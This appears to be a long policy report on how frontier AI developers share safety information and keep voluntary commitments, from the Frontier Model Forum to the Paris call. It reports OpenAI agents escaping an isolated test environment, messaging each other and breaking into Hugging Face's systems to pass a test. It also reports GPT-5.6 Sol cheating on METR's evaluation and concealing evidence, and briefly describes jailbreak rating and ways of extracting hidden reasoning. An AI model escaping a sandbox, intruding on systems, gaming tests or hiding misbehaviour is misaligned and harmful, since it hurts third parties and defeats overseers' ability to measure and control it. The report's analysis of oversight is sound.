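The annual report lists four workstreams: biology, cyber attacks, the security of AI systems themselves, and "frontier AI frameworks", which are developers' policies for managing severe risks. By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had added a fifth on nuclear risks. In the biology group, experts from inside and outside the member companies discuss threats, tests and safeguards. In March 2025 the group proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers, depending on whether they should be published, shared only with trusted experts, or kept private. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed test result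 could help someone build a weapon, but it also makes the Forum's work harder to judge from outside.

Some of what the Forum supports is public. Its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors financed the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which supports outside research. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Companies, regulators and academic researchers can use the test.

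The Frontier Model Forum has also published a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do things its safeguards forbid. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a rating that combines four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. A common scale would help companies that exchange jailbreaks decide which to fix first.

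### What the sharing agreement allows

All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, or ways of corrupting the data on which a model trains.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be behind them.
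- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or act autonomously.

Before the agreement, the Forum shared information in a more limited way. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

Only member companies can receive information under the agreement, and they can use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting threats and generating training data to close a known safety gap. These limits reassure a company that its rivals won't exploit what it tells them, and they help keep the exchange within antitrust law. They are probably hard to enforce, though, because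 an engineer who learns how a rival's safeguards work can't forget it when she returns to building products.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, the material developers share includes safety classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests or answers) and, in limited cases, information about users' prompts and the model's output.

The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share, so a member that discovers a serious flaw can apparently still keep it to itself.

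### What has the sharing achieved?

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum's May brief called the first year's results promising and said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

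Neither document describes a specific improvement or gives any numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged. The claims may well be true, since a company that receives a working jailbreak from a rival has an obvious reason to test it on its own models. But the claims come from a body that the companies fund and govern.

The Forum could publish more without helping attackers. It could report how many vulnerabilities members shared in a year, how many affected more than one company's models, and how long the companies took to fix them. The nuclear industry's INPO also kept its plant ratings private, but plants faced pressure from an insurer and a regulator as well. Nothing in the Forum's arrangement puts comparable pressure on its members.

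The Forum next plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It is also considering how to share with governments. Meserole told Congress that many developers already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. The advice is sensible because trust takes time to build, but it also suits the Forum, which runs one of the existing channels.

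### Why rivals shared information about model copying

The clearest outside report of companies sharing through the Forum concerns model copying through distillation. Distillation means sending many questions to a stronger model and training another model on its answers. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum calls distillation "adversarial" when someone does it covertly or against the developer's terms of use.

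Answers that include a model's reasoning are especially useful to someone trying to copy the model, so companies usually hide the full reasoning from users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes ways around this, such as giving the model a line of reasoning and asking it to correct the mistakes. Copying is hard to detect because honest users make the same requests.

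Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. Bloomberg called the collaboration rare.

The Forum presents copying as a safety problem because a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. A copy that writes code well, for instance, may have learned little of the original's safety training. Meserole added that once someone releases such a model openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards. The concern is real, but copying also costs the developers money, because a competitor can get cheaply what they paid a great deal to build, so the companies would have had a reason to cooperate even if they didn't care about safety.

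Several things make this kind of information easy to share. The offender is an outsider, so a company that reports an attempt doesn't have to admit a mistake of its own. All three companies stand to lose customers to the copier. Pooling evidence also helps each of them, because someone blocked by one company can move on to the next. Other safety information is less convenient:

| Information | What a company gains by sharing it | What it risks |
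|---|---|---|
| An outsider is copying models | Rivals' evidence helps it catch the same copier | Little, beyond revealing how it detects copying |
| A jailbreak works on several companies' models | Rivals may send back jailbreaks or fixes of their own | Some embarrassment that its safeguards failed |
| Its unreleased model has a dangerous capability | Others can prepare defences | Rivals learn what it is building |
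| Its own agents escaped from a test | Others can check their systems for the same weakness | Bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators |

On this reasoning, companies will share most readily when an outsider is to blame and least readily when they are to blame themselves. The limited public evidence fits this. Members had already exchanged jailbreaks by February, so they sometimes share even when their sales aren't at stake. Because exchanges under the agreement are confidential, outsiders hear only about the ones someone chooses to disclose. The companies may have been more willing to let the press hear about Chinese copying than about their own failures.

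### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI includes the groups that the Forum leaves out. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016 and promised equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members on its board. It grew to more than 100 partners, including companies, universities, charities and news organisations. Companies and charitable foundations fund it. At least on paper, it therefore meets even the stricter definition of a multi-stakeholder initiative.

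In October 2020 Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership. It wrote that civil society had a shrinking role there, and that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, while the Partnership's approach was based on ethics and risk assessment.

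The resignation reflects one organisation's judgment, and other civil society groups stayed. But it closely resembles the walkout of unions and NGOs from the Fair Labor Association. A group that wants a product banned will always find it hard to get a ban from a body that includes the companies selling it.

Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), an essay by the researcher Nanjira Sambuli, describes similar problems across the field without discussing the Partnership. Equal board seats don't solve any of them. Participation takes time and money that small organisations don't have. Civil society groups that depend on a company's money are unlikely to oppose it strongly. If the forum can't enforce anything, the larger participants can make the real decisions elsewhere.

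The Partnership's later work was more specific. In October 2023 it published draft guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The recommendations depend on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it, from a closed internal system to a model anyone can download. For the most capable models, the Partnership favoured starting with restricted access. It also asked developers to report safety incidents so that others could learn from them. This guidance is close to a code of conduct (level 2), but companies follow it voluntarily and no auditor checks whether they do.

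The Partnership had also published a framework for AI-generated media in February 2023, with OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC among its early supporters. Supporters later wrote public case studies of how they had applied it. These closely resemble what John Ruggie had planned for the Global Compact, and they have the same weakness, because each company chooses what to write about itself. Even so, the Forum has published less about how its members use what they share.

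### Who learned about the Hugging Face attack, and when?

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of how information moves when something goes wrong. Most of the timeline comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, so it largely reflects the company's own account. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. The agents could download software through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. They learned to use it to leave messages for one another and later to reach the internet.

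| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team notices both disallowed internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory has crashed, and OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI's incident responders |
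| 6 July | OpenAI reports the vulnerability | JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack that took place from 11 to 13 July, without knowing who was responsible | The public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | Neither company has yet made the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | Hugging Face |
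| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public |

During the attack, the agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that serve its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test.

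Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. The dates are consistent with this, but by OpenAI's account, most of the delay came before it knew its agents were involved. It linked them to the attack on 20 July and told Hugging Face the same day. Better monitoring would have helped more than faster notification.

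OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in May, in June and on 5 July, and the company now accepts that some of these could have triggered an earlier response. No one outside OpenAI had yet come to serious harm, so these were near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argued in its 12 May brief that near misses and early warning signs belong in voluntary sharing channels, since they may not be serious enough for a formal report to the authorities.

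A warning in June could have prompted the other members to check whether their own agents were exchanging messages through shared software. Anthropic, at least, might have found this useful, because it had similar incidents. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board, so they would not have known to warn other companies. Regular conversations between the engineers who run these tests might have helped, because a strange event is harder to dismiss when another company has seen it too.

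The agreement could not have reached the companies most directly affected, JFrog and Hugging Face, because neither is a member of the Forum. OpenAI contacted each of them itself. It didn't need a forum to report the flaw to JFrog, which it did the day after discovering the scale of the problem, following the well-established cybersecurity practice of telling a software's maker about a flaw privately.

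### Did any forum play a part?

No forum is publicly known to have played a part. In its account of the initial response, OpenAI mentions the security company CrowdStrike, JFrog, Hugging Face, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but not the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Publications* page listed nothing about the attack as of 10 September.

The Forum may still have acted, because its members exchange information in confidence and could have discussed the attack in detail without leaving a public record. It never claimed to handle such cases officially. At a workshop in May, whose slides appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

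There is slight evidence that private channels were not giving everyone the information they wanted. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that industry executives had publicly called for a fuller explanation. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing its review. The executives may simply have wanted the details made public, so their demands are weak evidence of what the Forum's members already knew.

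OpenAI also limited the independent review by METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the discovery on 5 July. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of the weeks when sharing information might have done the most good.

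Companies hesitate to report near misses, plausibly because, as the Forum's brief suggests, they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The Forum therefore recommends that telling others about a problem should not inadvertently create a legal duty to report it. This would probably encourage openness between companies, but regulators could then be the last to learn about problems.

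The Forum cites aviation as an industry to learn from, and American aviation has handled this problem fairly well. Pilots and controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a public database, so other airlines and outside researchers can study them.

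## Have frontier developers kept the promises they made together?

Frontier developers have kept their joint promises only in part. Since 2023, they have signed four joint codes of conduct (level 2), each backed by governments. Most of the leading companies published the safety policies they promised at a summit in Seoul, but four of them have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous. Outsiders can check what companies publish much more easily than what they do. Only the EU's code is backed by a law, and the fines under that law are too recent to have shown much effect.

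None of the four codes created an organisation whose members vote, and each company pays its own compliance costs. The codes differ mainly in what becomes public and in what can happen to a company that breaks them.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU code of practice | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 | November 2026 |
| Government behind it | United States | Britain and South Korea | European Union | France |
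| Companies that signed | 16 | 20 | Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, among others | 10 |
| Notable absences | xAI, Mistral | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta | Google, Meta |
| What should become public | Reports on each model's abilities and limits | A safety framework from each company | Little, because most documents go to the regulator | Test results that aren't sensitive |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody | Nobody | The EU's AI Office | Not yet clear |
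| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty | Possible fines under the AI Act | No sanctions announced |

Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, observed that no independent international body has the mandate or capacity to check whether companies and countries meet such commitments. Researchers and campaign groups have tried to do some of this checking from outside.

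### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. In a three-page text, they promised to:

- test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
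- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have read it as imposing almost no duties. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

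In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. Protecting model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point only if it had itself published the evidence by the end of 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

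The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies scored lowest on model-weight security, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) met two of the three indicators. Rewards for reporting flaws had the second lowest average, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

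The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content, is misleading. Half of the companies didn't make audio or image models and so met most of these indicators without doing anything. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which is still good.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that membership makes companies keep their promises. The Forum admits only companies that have already published safety guidelines, and one of the 30 indicators gave a point largely for belonging to it. All six had also signed in the first round, but the other first-round signatory, Inflection, scored only 37 per cent, so signing early doesn't explain the high scores either. The Forum's members may have scored higher because they have the most staff to write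 safety documents.

### What a disclosure score measures

A low score in this study may mean only that a company disclosed nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company could guard its model weights well and keep its methods secret, since a detailed description would help a thief. Secrecy is harder to excuse when a company offers rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of won't attract any reports.

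A company may score highly because it is good at paperwork. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that fitted a commitment, even if the company's other actions undermined that commitment. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

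The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Unlike the studies of Responsible Care, this study did not compare signatories with companies that hadn't signed, and its only data were the companies' own publications. It recommends that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done about each commitment, partly to show whether their behaviour has changed. Such reports would help, but they would still be the companies' own accounts.

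### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are narrower and more demanding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main provisions. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment, set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In extreme cases, it promised not to develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". It also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out.

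Publishing a framework was the simplest thing the signatories promised, and whether a company has done so is easy to check. By November 2025, 18 months after making the promise, eight of the 20 had not published one, including Mistral, the leading French developer, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Evidence collected up to June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still showed no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

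Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the content of the other twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

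The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33 and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 per cent. The weakest items included:

- **Unknown risks.** No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of danger it had not already listed.
- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.
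- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

A framework combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. In governance it would score 75 per cent, while the median company scored 20 per cent. A company can appoint a risk officer or involve its auditors even though the science of AI risk is immature, so at least some of the shortfall is probably due to a lack of will.

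Low scores do not mean that these companies broke their promises. The Seoul text didn't require companies to do everything that a nuclear operator does, and Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational. Cohere did publish a framework, unlike Mistral. The assessors disclose a possible conflict of interest. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

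A company can have a good framework without following it. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber attacks, and the final version, published in August, omitted them.

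### The promise to stop

The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous is the most important of the Seoul commitments, because keeping it could cost a company a great deal. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

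It is harder to say whether any company has broken the Seoul commitment itself. The quoted promise makes no exception for careless rivals, so a policy that lets a company continue because others have seems to conflict with it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks measure risk relative to competitors' models. A developer can then say that its model adds little to the existing danger and remains below the threshold. This means the accepted level of risk can rise without anyone formally breaking a promise.

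Companies may still stop when they think it necessary, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a company alone decides when to stop, outsiders have no clear promise to hold it to.

### How do the companies compare in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and could give more weight to those they thought most important. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The table shows the institute's grades beside the results of the two earlier studies.

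| Company | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Published safety framework (2025) | Overall index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
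| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

The percentages in the two middle columns are not comparable, because one rubric measures whether a company did anything that fits a short text and the other measures whether its policy would meet the standards of a mature high-risk industry. The companies' ranking is more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places under all three methods, so their lead probably doesn't depend on the choice of rubric. But all three methods give credit for disclosure, so the lead could partly reflect a greater willingness to publish.

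The index has the same weakness as the earlier studies, in that the institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. For example, it lists Anthropic's safety framework as "substantially implemented" on the strength of Anthropic's own survey answer. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a campaign more than safety.

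Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, so the objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do at Seoul.

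### Why the EU code is different

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the technical standards that will spell out these duties aren't due until August 2027 or later, so the code serves in their place until then. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and civil society groups. This process was far more open than the negotiations behind the White House commitments.

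Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they obey the law, and those that don't must show this some other way. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

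The code is also more precise than its predecessors. In the White House commitments, companies promised only to share information about risks. Under the EU code, a company must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the problem. It must then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem and keep the records for at least five years. It must also tell the AI Office how it intends each model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse to discuss.

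Most of this information goes to the regulator, so outsiders may learn less about compliance with the EU code than about compliance with weaker ones. Mistral, for example, signed the code but has no public framework. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, as the code requires. The public has to rely on the AI Office to find out whether it did, much as the residents of Gujarat relied on their pollution regulator.

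### Has the EU code changed anything yet?

There is some evidence that companies acted in anticipation of new laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. Meta improved its framework without signing the code, which suggests that the laws mattered more than signing did. The effects of the EU's law are hard to separate from those of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

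Anthropic's documents suggest that the laws may hold companies to a minimum without stopping them from weakening commitments that go beyond it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework", which sets out how it will meet the Californian and European rules. Stelling and colleagues considered the framework less comprehensive than Anthropic's existing voluntary policy. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from the voluntary policy.

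OpenAI is another doubtful case. According to the index, which drew on OpenAI's own survey answers, the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents, although it had signed a code with reporting deadlines. The duty applies regardless of internal policy, but a company without a written procedure may struggle to meet a two-day deadline.

All this evidence dates from before August 2026, so it can't show what companies do now that they can be fined. It gives some support to the argument, made in defence of the UN Global Compact, that voluntary norms may become binding rules. Companies promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024, and within about 16 months both the EU code and Californian law required them. Nobody knows whether lawmakers would have taken longer without those promises.

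Turning these promises into law can weaken them, because a company that faces a fine for breaking its own framework will want the framework to say as little as possible. A commitment such as "We may consider a pause" is almost impossible to violate. The EU code partly avoids this problem because it sets some requirements itself, such as the reporting deadlines.

### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security came out of a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers that French President Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Civil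 society groups, including SaferAI, also signed.

It covers few frontier developers, since only three of the nine companies in the 2026 index signed. Google and Meta, which had joined a voluntary White House accord in September, did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese governments, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) does not list Britain or Japan among the signatories and reports that no official EU representatives took part. The EU's absence is odd, since it already has a code with fines.

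The signatory developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, and have ways to shut the models down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

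The signatories also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, so these warnings could in principle cover a case like the July attack, unlike those under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. But the signatories have so far agreed only to study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

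For outsiders, the most useful promise may be to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Researchers could then compare how models performed in tests instead of scoring what companies write about their policies. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. It is too early to say whether the signatories have kept their word, but the repository will be an easy first check, because anyone can see whether it exists and which companies' results are missing.

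## Can a safety standard be written before the science is settled?

Standard-setters can already write useful rules about how AI developers test models, record risks and report incidents. They can't yet write a reliable rule for when a frontier model is safe, because nobody has settled what to measure, whether the tests measure it, or how much risk is acceptable. Strict rules based on a poor test may make things worse, since companies will design their models to pass it. But waiting leaves companies without a common rule while they release new models. Provisional rules are probably the best compromise, as long as the companies they bind don't decide when to relax them.

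### What is unsettled

In Gujarat, the regulator knew which pollutants mattered, instruments could measure them, and the law set a limit. The main problem was getting auditors to report honestly. An honest auditor of a frontier model would still face three difficulties.

- **What to measure.** An auditor could look at what a model is able to do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold up. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another.
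- **Validity**, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model may fail a test of hacking skill because it lacks the skill, or because the testers gave it poor tools.
- **What result is safe enough.** Science can help estimate the chance of an accident, but not how large a chance people should accept.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, considered several topics urgent and ready for standards, including terminology, incident response plans and shared testing practices. NIST thought that other topics, such as methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers, still needed basic research. Its view that testing practices were ready for standards now looks optimistic.

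### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

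GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
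|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. The highest figure is far longer than any task in the test, so it is an extrapolation. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

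Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method, but not under either of the others. The right method depends partly on the standard's purpose. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it leaves out part of the danger, which is the model's ability to find and exploit hidden flaws. Counting cheating as success isn't right either, because a model that steals the answer to a long task hasn't shown that it could do the task.

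Tests of behaviour have a different problem, because a certifier can't tell from a low rate of misbehaviour alone whether a model is safe or good at hiding what it does. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which included attempts to conceal evidence. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that telling a safe model from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers don't usually get before a release.

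### Certifying with an imperfect test

Even a fairly good test can produce an awkward certificate. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are unsafe. A test catches six of these, and wrongly fails nine of the 90 safe ones:

| | Certified | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Unsafe | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The certificate is useful to buyers because only 4.7 per cent of certified models are unsafe (4 out of 85), compared with 10 per cent of all models. But if every unsafe model eventually causes an accident, four of the ten accidents will involve a certified model. People who took the label to mean "safe" will feel deceived, and may stop trusting it even though choosing a certified model more than halved their risk.

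Members, by contrast, can correctly object that most failing verdicts are wrong, since nine of the 15 failed models are safe. Companies seem unlikely to agree to delay a product, or to expel a member, on that evidence. They will probably want a right to retest. If the test's errors are random, allowing one retest would pass about eight of the nine safe models, but it would also pass two or three additional unsafe ones.

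The body could instead make the test harder to pass. Suppose the stricter version catches nine of the ten unsafe models but fails 27 safe ones. Only one of the 64 certified models is now unsafe, which makes the label more reliable, but three-quarters of the failed models are safe. Moving the pass mark helps either buyers or members and hurts the other group, so only a better test can help both.

The result also depends on who applies. If adverse selection meant that 50 of the 100 models were unsafe, the original test would certify 65 models, of which 20 (31 per cent) would be unsafe.

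Nobody can fill in this table for frontier models, because that would require knowing which models are actually unsafe, and there is no equivalent of the Gujarat researchers' second set of pollution readings to check against. There are also few frontier models, and developers keep changing them, so a certifier can't learn its error rate from a long record of similar products.

### When strict rules miss their purpose

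Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, distinguishes two ways a standard can fail. A company may adopt a rule on paper but ignore it in practice, which is the decoupling that Behnam and MacLean analysed. Or it may follow the rule faithfully without achieving the rule's purpose. Wijen argues that in "opaque" fields, fixing one of these problems tends to make the other worse.

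A field is opaque when outsiders struggle to see what companies do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. Companies can then easily fake compliance, and well-meaning ones may not know how to comply. Detailed rules that are the same for everyone, with strong incentives and standard "best practices", are the natural remedy, but they may be wrong for many of the companies that follow them when causes are complicated and circumstances differ. They also stop companies from trying something better.

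One of his examples is a ban on child labour. In a very poor region, a strictly enforced ban may reduce a family's income so much that the family can no longer afford school. Limiting children's hours and tasks, and requiring employers to provide schooling, might help them more. Similarly, fixed quotas for a fish stock may fail because the fish migrate.

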